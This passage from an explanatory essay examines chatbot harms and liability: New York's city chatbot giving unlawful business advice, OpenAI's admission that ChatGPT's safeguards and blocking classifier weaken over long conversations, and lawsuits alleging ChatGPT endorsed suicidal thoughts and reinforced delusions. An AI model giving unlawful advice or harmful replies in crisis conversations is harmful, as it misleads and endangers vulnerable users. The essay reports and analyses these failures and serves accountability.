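The chatbot had no check of each answer against the city's rules. Staff could have written approved answers about the minimum wage or the duty to accept cash, for ordinary code to insert. Less predictable questions would have needed a check against official pages, which can also make errors, or a referral to a person. Taxpayers paid for the chatbot, and an owner who followed its advice would have risked a penalty. The journalists showed that the advice was unlawful but did not establish that any business had acted on it.

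### Safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows

The New York chatbot could give a wrong answer to a single question, while some of the most serious claims against OpenAI concern harm that built up over many messages.

In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its own rules many messages later. OpenAI also said that the classifier it uses to block replies that go against the model's safety training had missed some, usually because it underestimated how serious the content was.

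Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards did not weaken. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful reply at each turn, independently of the others, a conversation of 1,000 turns would have about a 63% chance of containing at least one. OpenAI's statement describes a worse problem, in which the chance at each turn can rise as the conversation goes on. A safety test made up of single questions would not detect that rise.

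The parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI. They allege that the company used blocking technology against requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI says it does block some self-harm content, but that blocking may have been of a different kind or may have failed in these conversations, so a court would have to establish what the system did.

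More suits followed, and in February 2026 a California court consolidated twelve of them, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Both decisions concern how the cases proceed, and neither is a finding that ChatGPT caused a death.

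Florida sued in June, and the eight other states followed in October, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims in parallel. Private plaintiffs filed four more suits on the same day as the eight states. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, says that one concerns the death of a 15-year-old. Some of the states also argue in their complaints that ChatGPT's guardrails are easy to get around. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment, because first filings often leave out relevant facts.

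OpenAI has since given ChatGPT break reminders, parental controls, and an option to have it alert a trusted contact. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%. By February 2026 the company was also testing models on simulated long conversations.

Of OpenAI's changes, safety summaries address the weakness most directly. They are short notes about earlier warning signs, which the model receives with the latest messages. OpenAI says that with them, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. If the first figure means that the share of safe replies rose by 39%, that share was at most 72% beforehand, presumably on conversations chosen to be difficult. The summaries scored 4.34 out of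 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, which could affect how ChatGPT treats someone later. OpenAI still describes recognizing risk that emerges over time as a difficult, long-term challenge.

These are the company's own measurements, and they don't show what happened in the conversations at issue in court. They do show that checking a whole conversation is at least partly feasible in 2026. The courts may have to decide, among other questions, whether OpenAI could and should have had such a check earlier. If the allegations are true, later fixes cannot undo the harm to the users and their families.

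### Whether users should have to check

One view is that people who use a tool known to make mistakes must verify its answers. Courts apply this to anyone who files a document, and UNC Law Library describes a new state court rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. The rule is reasonable for lawyers, who are paid for their judgment and can look up a case in minutes. No supplier of a general chatbot could check every way its customers use its answers.

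The argument that users should check a chatbot's answers is weaker when the company can check them more easily. Air Canada could have corrected one answer for all its customers, while each customer would have had to notice that the chatbot contradicted the airline's website. A shopkeeper usually asks a city's chatbot whether a practice is legal because they don't know, and checking the answer means doing the research the chatbot was supposed to save them. Somebody in a mental health crisis may be unable to check anything.

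Companies often respond with a warning, but there is little evidence that warnings change behaviour. Willison (2025) recalls expecting the publicity around *Mata v. Avianca* to stop other lawyers from making the same mistake. The case made front pages and the penalty was public, yet the number of known cases grew from a handful to more than 2,000. The numbers began to fall in 2026, which Charlotin attributed mostly to the technology.

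But his database can't show that warnings fail, because it records only people who did not check properly. Thousands of others may have read about the fine and looked up their citations. New York's chatbot isn't a good test either, because the city changed the answers and the warnings at about the same time. A proper experiment would give similar people the same mixture of true and false answers, show a warning to half of them, and count how many in each group caught the false ones.

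Warnings can protect a company even if users ignore them. OpenAI's warnings helped it defeat Walters's claim. New York warned people not to rely on the chatbot for its intended purpose. The shop could make checking easier by showing the relevant sentence of its returns policy beside the assistant's answer. Air Canada's chatbot only linked to the page that contradicted its answer.
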